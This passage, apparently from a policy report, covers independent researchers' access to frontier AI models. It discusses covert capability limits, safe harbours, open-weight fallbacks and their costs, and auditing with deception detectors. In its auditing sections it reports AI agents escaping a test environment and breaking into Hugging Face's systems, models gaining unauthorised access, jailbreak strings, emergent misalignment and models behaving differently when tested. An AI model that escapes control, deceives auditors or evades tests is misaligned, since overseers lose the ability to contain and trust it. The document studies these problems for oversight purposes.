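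Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage Zvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The limits could still affect a large share of those organisations' requests. If they used Claude as much as the average customer, that share would be at least 30%. They probably used it more, which would make the share smaller.

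Secret limits are especially bad for safety testing. An evaluator measuring how much Fable could speed up AI research might have got a falsely low score with no reason to doubt it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports objections from open-model researchers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while undermining everyone else's.

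Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised for hiding the restriction and reversed that decision. It kept the restriction, but app users would now see a notice when Fable passed their request to Opus 4.8, and API users would get a reason for the refusal. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, considered this a reasonable outcome. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from developing leading models with Fable, but made a serious mistake by hiding the restriction.

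Safety researchers worried that the classifier would catch their work too. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that research on making training safer, or on how models work internally, is close to ordinary model development. Its author asked many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the limits. After Anthropic made the limits visible, a reader reported that Fable had switched to Opus while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. This looks like a false positive, but it is only one report, and the paper may not have been about alignment.

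In Anthropic's own test, Fable refused safety-research requests only slightly more often than Mythos and less often than any older Claude model in the comparison. The test used single coding requests with a clear safety purpose, which should be the easiest to recognise as safety research, so it is weak evidence about long agent runs or work that could serve both safety and capability research.

Fable's other filters caused better-documented problems. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus answered the questions Fable refused and 56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Fable also refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on long tasks. Some evaluators had to search separate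 log files to find out which model had done the work, and a red-teamer who missed the switch to Opus could have blamed Fable for something Opus did.

Anthropic has since loosened some filters. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology classifier to allow more harmless uses, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes. Fable 5.1, released in September, lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. Its filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept the limits on AI development for Fable 5.1, which cover a narrow set of tasks such as building systems for large-scale training.

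### Consolidation so far

Neither episode involved a merger. Consolidation among model makers has mostly happened through hiring. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Amazon hired Adept's founders, and Google hired Character.AI's founders. The smaller companies survived but largely stopped trying to build leading general-purpose models. SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of Grok, outright in 2026, but this didn't reduce the number of suppliers because SpaceX had no competing model.

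Researchers can still request access from several suppliers, but these are not fully independent of one another. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic, sell it computing and develop their own models. An investor doesn't necessarily influence decisions about researchers' accounts, but shared finances and infrastructure create more ways for the same problem to affect several of these companies at once.

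AI companies have also bought into the testing business. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data and runs model evaluations, and hired its chief executive. Reuters soon reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to end most of its work with the company. Google had reason to fear that Meta could learn about its models through Scale. A testing firm that depends on several developers for access could likewise lose access to the others' models if one of them bought a stake in it.

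OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes open-source software for red-teaming AI applications. Researchers can keep using the published code even if OpenAI changes its plans. But OpenAI can now influence which attacks the tool's developers work on next, and a competitor may not want to send its test results to a product OpenAI owns.

A purchase like this could reduce the supply of outside testing without removing any model from the market. Nonprofits such as METR are harder to buy because they have no shares to sell, although an AI company can still hire their staff.

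### A safe harbour for good-faith testers

In the 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two commitments by AI companies that would protect researchers without relying on competition. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close their accounts for doing so. The Stanford HAI brief on third-party research is based on this paper.

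Account closures were a real concern at the time. Earlier that year, the artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus wrote in IEEE Spectrum that Midjourney had banned Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films. He opened two more accounts to continue the work, and the company banned those too.

The technical promise is harder to carry out because a company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker posing as one. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or other trusted organisations vouch for researchers, and that disputed suspensions get an independent review. Either arrangement would take some of the decision away from the company under study. Longpre and colleagues also noted that some companies already had legal safe harbours for conventional security research, but that Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to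 decide who was acting in good faith.

Companies have since made more progress on legal protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks when Fable 5 returned in July. Such a programme gives researchers an approved way to report the flaws a company asks about, which is narrower than permission to study whatever they think matters.

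For sensitive work, companies have mostly vetted researchers themselves. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relax some restrictions for approved users. These schemes can give testers more access than a safe harbour would, because an account protected by a safe harbour may still face the same filters as everyone else's. But the company decides whom to approve, so if only two suppliers remained and both rejected a researcher, a university's support would not help unless the companies had agreed to accept it.

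Companies may also see less need for outside red-teamers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had matched outside bug bounty participants on the same eight questions about biological weapons. Anthropic chose those questions, so the comparison doesn't test whether outsiders would find problems the company hadn't thought to look for. Anthropic and its partners spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and Amazon's researchers still found a way past them.

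A safe harbour would not have prevented either of the 2026 disruptions. One came from a government order, which a company can't promise to ignore. The other came from Fable's research limits, which weakened the model's answers but didn't close anyone's account.

The case for keeping some restrictions is strong when a model could do serious damage. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups develop biological weapons. If anyone could get unfiltered access by claiming to be a researcher, so could members of those groups. Honest testers can cause harm too. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes evaluations in which three Claude models, running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards in an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment, gained unauthorised access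 to real computer systems.

That accident is a good reason to require secure test environments and to check them before handing over an unfiltered model, but a much weaker reason to close the account of someone testing the public version, whose safeguards are still on. Closer supervision can also improve the research. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government red-teamers found more sophisticated vulnerabilities when the company gave them deeper access, including versions of its models with no protections.

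## Open-weight models as a fallback

Researchers who have downloaded an open model could keep working on it through a suspension like Fable 5's in June 2026. Whether an open model can replace a closed one depends on what they are studying.

### What a downloaded copy allows

Once researchers download a model's weights, nobody else can quietly change their copy. A closed model's developer can adjust its filters or hidden instructions between two runs of the same test, and the tester may never find out. Two groups with downloaded weights can confirm that they are testing the same model by comparing checksums, short codes that change if any part of a file changes. These advantages apply only to copies that researchers run themselves. A hosting company may compress the same open model or change the software around it, so results from a host need almost as much caution as results from any other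 API.

Red-teamers working with open-weight models also have no account to lose, so they can make thousands of attempts without triggering a developer's classifiers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that red teams can attack an open model with the same public tools real attackers would use, which makes the exercise more realistic.

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, so ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what the model could do if misused. Retraining it on harmful examples can remove the refusals and reveal more of that ability. Researchers with white-box access can also change the activity inside a model and see whether its behaviour changes, which is better evidence of causation than a correlation between the two.

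### What it can't show

Studying Kimi, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reveals little about whether Claude is safe. Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable's safeguards by attacking Fable, and they couldn't have found it in another company's model. Much of a closed model's protection is also outside its weights, in classifiers, account monitoring and staff who review suspicious use. Downloading an open model also wouldn't have helped METR discover that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

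Open models can still provide a useful baseline, as Kimi K2.7 did when Anthropic repeated Amazon's test on other models.

### What it costs to run a very large model

A lab that runs its own copy of a model pays for chips instead of tokens, and the weights have to fit in the memory of those chips:

> memory for the weights = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are a model's individual weights, and a trillion of them take up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits each, 1 TB at 8 bits or 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Real files are somewhat larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, which should come to 1.4 TB, but Hyperstack, a cloud company, says the download is 1.56 TB. With the same overhead, a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would take up about 0.56 TB.

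Most very large open models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each token. Lushbinary's *Self-Host Kimi K2.7 Code* reports that one such model uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for each token, and warns against buying hardware sized for the smaller number. All of the weights have to stay in memory because the next token may need a different part of the model.

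Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and a standard server has eight of them, for 1,128 GB. A 4-bit trillion-parameter model fits on one server and leaves about 570 GB for the text being processed. An 8-bit version leaves little more than 100 GB. Moonshot's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* gives a minimum of 16 chips, or two servers, for an 8-bit model of this size with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The cloud company Spheron lists the 16-bit files for Kimi K2.7 Code at about 2,200 GB, which would nearly fill two servers and leave little memory for text.

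The table assumes a rent of $4 per H200 per hour, though rents vary with the supplier and the length of the lease. At $2 an hour, every cost would halve.

| Model and format | Weights | H200 chips | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 4-bit | 0.56 TB | 8 | $32 | $23,040 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 8-bit | about 1 TB | 16 | $64 | $46,080 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 16-bit | about 2.2 TB | 24 | $96 | $69,120 |
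| 2.8 trillion parameters, 4-bit | 1.56 TB | 16 | $64 | $46,080 |

The last row is close to the minimum for Kimi K3. One user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on two servers, with the weights filling about 103 GB of each chip. According to Yotta Labs (2026), Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips. A company with thousands of customers needs that much capacity more than a research group that can leave a test running overnight.

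Renting is cheaper than paying a host by the token if the server completes enough runs:

> break-even runs per hour = hourly rent ÷ what a host charges per run

The agent run in the earlier worked example has 3 million input tokens, 95% of them cached, and 40,000 output tokens. If a host charges $1 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.10 for cached input and $4 for output, which is close to DeepSeek's August price for V4-Pro, each run costs about 60 cents. A server that costs $32 an hour would have to finish 54 runs an hour to match that price.

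An 800-run study would take 15 hours at that rate and cost about $476 either way. The rent would be $1,280 if the server managed only 20 runs an hour, and $256 if it managed 100. To break even, the server would have to generate about 600 tokens a second, which is plausible with many runs in parallel but not with one run at a time. A month's lease would break even only if the group did about 48 such studies, far more than most university labs need.

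The calculation is similar for the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI describes it as a further-trained version of K3 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*), so it should need about the same hardware. Moonshot charges $2 for input and $10 for output (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), the same prices as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. If cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input, the example run costs $1.27 and 16 chips have to complete about 50 runs an hour. A group that moved a black-box study from Sol to Kimi might therefore save nothing.

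These figures leave out the time it takes to get a model working. *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, lists the H200 set-up as verified but rates it "hard". The user with 16 chips hit a memory bug in vLLM and had to switch to another program. Ten hours of debugging on two servers would add $640 in rent, plus wages.

Hosts that sell tokens rarely let customers inspect a model's internals, so white-box researchers usually need hardware they control, even when buying tokens would be cheaper. Retraining needs more hardware still, because updating every weight with standard methods takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 TB for a trillion-parameter model. That would fill 114 H200s, which means renting 15 servers for a total of $480 an hour. Cheaper methods freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones.

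Many white-box studies can use much smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes 64 GB and fits on one H200, which costs $4 an hour. The half-billion-parameter models that Turner, Soligo and their colleagues used would take only about 1 GB.

### Sharing one running copy

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the service at Northeastern University that runs on a public supercomputer, spreads the cost of a large model over many researchers. NDIF keeps open models loaded. A researcher uses the NNsight software library to write a short program on a laptop that specifies which values inside the model to record or change. NDIF runs the program on its shared copy and sends back the results, so the researcher doesn't have to download the weights or rent chips.

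Sharing a server can save a lot of money because white-box researchers often spend days thinking about a few minutes of computation. If 20 groups each needed a $32-an-hour server for 5% of the month, separate monthly leases would cost a total of $460,800 a month. One shared server would cost $23,040, although the groups would sometimes have to queue.

Researchers using NDIF can study only the models it chooses to host, and they need separate hardware for heavy retraining. The service also depends on public funding. If the funding ended, a group could run its NNsight programs on its own copy of the weights but would have to pay for the chips.

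### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model on December 3, 2026, scored 337 on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 177 days behind closed models. Developers may have reached these levels sooner with private models.

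Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a stronger open model, because it is measured from the date a closed model first reached the same score. On a separate index, Kimi scored 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points.

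Most other estimates put open models further behind. In May, Epoch AI found that they had lagged by an average of four months since January on its general index. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The measured lag also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the answers can leak into its training data. The 93-day figure is therefore probably optimistic.

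For safety research, the gap between open and closed models matters more in dangerous abilities than in general ability. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, UK AISI found in July that two leading open models trailed closed models by about 4 to 7 months on cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat larger on long, multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber gap at 6 to 7 months in October, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

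### Whether safety findings carry over

Measurements of dangerous abilities in open-weight models transfer badly to closed models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared K3 with closed models on tasks such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models with strong cyber skills. A researcher who could test only K3 would have underestimated what the best closed models could do for an attacker.

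Safeguards differ between developers too. CAISI put the same kinds of sensitive biology questions to a group of American models and to GLM-5.2, another open model from Z.ai. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer of the questions than the American models did, and it also helped develop exploits. Anyone who used GLM-5.2's refusal rate as an estimate for the American models would have underestimated how cautious they were.

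Attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on closed models. The strings worked on 66% of requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of requests to Anthropic's Claude 2. Open models were useful for discovering this type of attack, but not for predicting how often it would succeed on other models.

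Emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training leads to broader bad behaviour, is a similar case. After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of questions about 20% of the time. Several open models showed the same effect, but generally less often. A lab that lost access to GPT-4o could still have studied how this kind of training spreads bad behaviour, but it would have had to test each closed model to find that model's rate.

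### Who publishes leading weights, and why

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek among those that Kimi overtook, and Z.ai and MiniMax also release their weights. Outside China, Amazon published Ergo, which has about 1.1 trillion parameters, on December 1, and the French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October. Tunguz (2026) also mentions Inkling, a slightly smaller model from the American company Thinking Machines.

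Chinese developers have a practical reason to give weights away. American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips, so they may not have enough machines to serve everyone who wants their models. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes open release as a way for developers to spread their influence using other companies' machines instead of their own chips. Amazon can gain in a different way, by renting computers to customers who run Ergo on them.

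Under the Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Exploring ChatGPT cites a Reuters report that Moonshot has sought up to 30% of revenue in some of these deals.

Academics who run K3 themselves don't have to share revenue with Moonshot, but those who use a host may pay for the host's revenue share through its prices. By late July seven hosts offered K3, and most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 for input and $15 for output, according to Willison (2026). A host that owes Moonshot 30% of its revenue has less room to charge less than Moonshot does.

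### What could stop new releases

A crash would make existing open models cheaper to run, but it would also reduce releases of new ones. Developers pay for training in advance and earn little or nothing directly from most downloads, so a struggling company could easily cut open releases. Amazon could afford to continue them for longer than a start-up could, but it would have less reason to if demand for its cloud had collapsed.

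Developers can also stop releasing weights without a crash. Interconnected notes that Alibaba has tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud. Giving away weights helps a company win users from better-known competitors, but it becomes less attractive once customers would pay for the model anyway.

Stricter licences have so far mostly affected businesses. MiniMax tightened its terms for commercial use but still lets universities, nonprofits and researchers use its model for non-commercial research, according to BestHub. An evaluator that tests models for paying clients might not qualify. Revenue-sharing agreements also create a legal risk. A host could once download a Chinese model without dealing with its developer. Interconnected argues that Moonshot's licence changes that and makes an American ban more of a danger.

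The Chinese government could restrict supply more directly. On October 16, 2026, it proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large language models, to its list of export controls. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, according to an account linked to state television, foreigners could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps. The controls would cover transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad. Under these rules, a Chinese API could stay available while new downloads stopped, even though researchers usually think of open weights as the more secure kind of access.

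There is little sign of a shutdown so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and completed the steps for open release and overseas licensing, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, after the proposal. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a sign that Beijing wants the power to cut off the supply but doesn't want to use it now. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "controllability" in a July speech, and argues that the government hasn't decided how to balance them.

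If Chinese releases stopped tomorrow, researchers would still have Kimi K3.1 Pro. Once that model fell behind Ergo's successors, they would depend on American and European developers, whose best open model was about three months further behind in December. An ageing model remains useful for studying how training shapes behaviour or for repeating an old experiment, but it becomes less useful for estimating what the newest systems can do as closed models improve.

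### The safety case against open release

A developer can't withdraw weights once they are published, which protects researchers' access but also lets criminals keep using the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a developer who publishes weights can no longer respond to misuse, because it can't monitor the copies, block a user or install a fix. They cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Researchers who test the safety of the released model therefore learn little about the altered versions that other people will make from it.

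The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026 by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, accepts most of this argument. It recommends treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since outsiders can remove its safeguards. But it also says developers should judge a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. By that standard, a model well behind the closed ones needs lighter precautions than one that matches them.

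The framework also points out that defenders can run and adapt open models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models while fending off a cyberattack. For riskier models, the framework suggests expanding access in stages and gives Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners tested the model before it became more widely available, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

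GLM-5.3 also shows the limits of staged release. In October, Epoch AI reported that the model could turn security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Early access gives defenders time to prepare, but attackers can use the model indefinitely once its weights are public. Z.ai has a commercial interest in defending open release, so its account of how well staging worked deserves some scepticism.

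Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable protection, because users can't easily restore knowledge that a model never had. Recent studies cited in the framework found that filtered models resisted harmful retraining much better than models given safeguards afterwards, and performed just as well on unrelated tasks. The protection weakens if someone supplies the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

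Toh and Jain would keep the most capable models off download sites and give auditors and red-teamers supervised access instead. They want independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes to define the tiers of access, which would take some control away from developers. Researchers would still need approval to study the strongest models, and could lose it. Research on how models work internally would be less affected, because much of it uses small models that Toh and Jain would leave open.

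## External auditing and how far money can replace access

An auditor who can't look inside a model can spend more money on querying it instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how well this works by simulating auditors with different levels of access, numbers of queries and sizes of detector. The detectors are small neural networks that use whatever the auditor can see to classify, for example, whether a reply is a lie.

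### What more queries can buy

At the lowest level of access, the detector receives only the model's output. The next level adds the model's confidence. Higher levels add the activity of the model's hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues ran every combination of access, queries and detector size 64 times to reduce the influence of chance.

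Their simplest task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. For example, a bank's model might approve 60% of applicants in one group and 50% in another. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and let the auditor make between 4 and 100 queries. With reasonably large detectors, extra queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3.

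Queries matter more here because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the answer. If an auditor simply compares two approval rates near 50%, and splits *n* queries equally between the groups, the uncertainty is:

> standard error ≈ 1 / √n

That is 5 percentage points with 400 queries. If prices double and the auditor can afford only 200, it rises to about 7 points.

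Goyal and colleagues scored the other two tasks with a measure called AUROC. For lie detection, it is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

In one of these tasks, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose substitutes that reversed the model's prediction but left its confidence about the same, which made the swap hard to spot. Detectors that saw only the yes-or-no output scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when detectors could also see the model's confidence, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer and by 0.05 with the first. Extra queries helped only detectors with some of this access, and only up to about 100 queries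 per model.

Anyone who tests a language model through an API has to trust that the replies come from the model they asked for, running as it does for everyone else. Anthropic's abandoned plan to secretly weaken some of Fable 5's answers gives auditors some reason to worry about this. An outsider might still notice something odd in a reply, because a page of text reveals far more about the model that wrote it than a yes or no does.

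Lie detection is the task closest to current safety research. Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In each transcript, a user asked whether a statement was true, and a separate instruction told the model to answer honestly or to deceive. The detector received the question and the reply but not that instruction.

| What the auditor had | Average AUROC |
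|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Access to a single hidden layer therefore improved the detectors' scores more than having 30 times as many transcripts did. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less on average, so a company could provide most of the benefit without opening up the whole model. Results varied between models, however. With only the reply text, detectors scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from Mistral. The Mistral model was also the only one for which more transcripts could make up for the lack of access to hidden layers.

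A detector with a score of 0.98 could still raise many more false alarms than it catches lies, because lies may be rare in ordinary use. Such a detector might catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If 10 of 10,000 replies were lies, it would catch about nine of them and raise about 500 false alarms, and someone would have to read every flagged reply.

The detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, or choosing an answer under pressure that the model wouldn't normally give. With full access and the most transcripts, the average fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. When the detector had access to hidden layers, extra transcripts usually made its results on new lies slightly worse, probably because it learned details specific to the lies in its training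 data. An auditor looking for a new form of deception therefore can't solve this problem by buying more of the same data.

These experiments are only a rough guide to audits of the leading models. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and the language models were far smaller than Kimi K3, let alone the models OpenAI and Anthropic run internally. "Compute" in the title also means the size of the detector, which never exceeded 200,000 parameters. Making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the lie-detection score when the auditor had 3,000 transcripts. This doesn't show that a larger computing budget would be of little use in a real audit, because auditors spend most of that budget running the model under study.

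A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues came closer to a real investigation. In their auditing game, teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team with only API access did not. The comparison doesn't show how much the weights and the data each helped, and an API team with more time or better methods might have succeeded. The advantage was smaller in another study Goyal and colleagues cite, in which deception detectors with internal access only slightly outperformed those without it.

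### Which audits a price rise would harm

If a short transcript in the lie-detection task uses 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens, it costs about 0.6 cents at the list price of Claude Opus 5.5. At that rate, 3,000 transcripts cost $18, so doubling the price would deter hardly any researchers.

At $1.97 each, as in the earlier worked example, 3,000 agent runs cost $5,910 and 100 cost $197. If access to one hidden layer were as useful for judging agent runs as it was for short replies, which nobody has shown, an auditor with that access could do slightly better with 100 runs than an auditor limited to outputs could with 3,000. If token prices then doubled, the first auditor's bill would rise by $197 and the second's by $5,910. Refusing access to internals can therefore make an auditor more vulnerable to a price rise.

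The table sorts some common audit questions by what would make them harder to answer.

| Audit question | If token prices double | If the company refuses access beyond its API |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | Less precise, though short queries are cheap | Little change |
| How often does an agent break a rule? | Fewer runs, so rare failures are easier to miss | Filters may hide what the model would do |
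| Is this reply a familiar kind of lie? | Little change for short replies, much more expensive for agent runs | Somewhat less accurate |
| Did the developer swap the answer? | Little change | Possibly no better than guessing |
| Did training give the model a hidden goal? | Somewhat fewer tests | Much harder |
| Does the company follow its own safety rules? | No direct effect | Close to impossible |

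A price rise mainly harms audits that need many long runs to measure how often something happens. Even if prices stay the same, companies can prevent auditors from answering the questions in the last three rows, and no research grant would get them the missing evidence.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of a serious incident in 2026 shows how little access an outside auditor may get. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation, which METR published in August. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

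Eighteen person-days is a short time to reconstruct what a group of agents did and why. More money for staff might have bought a longer investigation if OpenAI had allowed one, but it wouldn't have let the researchers question the model.

Apollo Research argues that outsiders' usual tests couldn't have caught the problem either, because outsiders often see only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. This problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which makes the final test less informative even when the evaluator has plenty of time.

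### The September promises

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies promised outside evaluators much deeper, "employee-like" access to training, testing and deployment. These embedded evaluators work inside an AI company and can see some of its internal systems and talk to its staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the leaders had called for pacing the development of the most powerful AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his pledge on September 12, after a similar one from Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

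Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published the open letter that Bak-Coleman later criticised over its members' ties to donors and companies. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
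- Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and can speak to the company's board. The company gets a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
- Companies don't punish evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
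- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

Some signatories run organisations that would do this work, including Transluce, so they have an interest in companies agreeing to it. Outsiders can still use the conditions to judge an agreement, and some of the conditions are demanding. The rule against other significant business could be harder for a large consultancy to meet than for a small nonprofit.

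In September, Anthropic appointed Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, to carry out its first embedded evaluation, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic is paying for the work, though Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company said pooled or government funding would be better. The Forum's conditions allow a fee as long as it doesn't depend on the result. But even then, an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to keep its client happy.

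OpenAI published principles for outside assessors on September 22. They include giving the company time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company ignored its own policy, because publishing that finding doesn't put anyone at risk.

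### Who controls publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

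Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control on October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, usually removes only confidential details, and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts.

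The companies have a reasonable argument about trade secrets. An embedded evaluator may see training methods that a competitor would pay a great deal to copy, and a company can't take back a leaked secret. Some evaluators work with several developers, and their staff may later take jobs at one of them. Deeper access would presumably reveal more than ordinary API access, which can already leak information. Goyal and colleagues cite studies in which researchers worked out characteristics of a closed model, extracted its training data, or used its answers to train another model.

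But evidence about risk is often valuable to competitors too. One person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Anthropic's redactions in METR's November assessment are a good example, because data showing which methods speed up Anthropic's work would help evaluators judge the risk but would also be useful to OpenAI. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making the data public, which is a strong argument for the Forum's condition that companies admit more than one evaluator.

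METR had accepted a similar arrangement for its review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could use in its public report. The four competitors probably would not have joined the same study without that right of approval.

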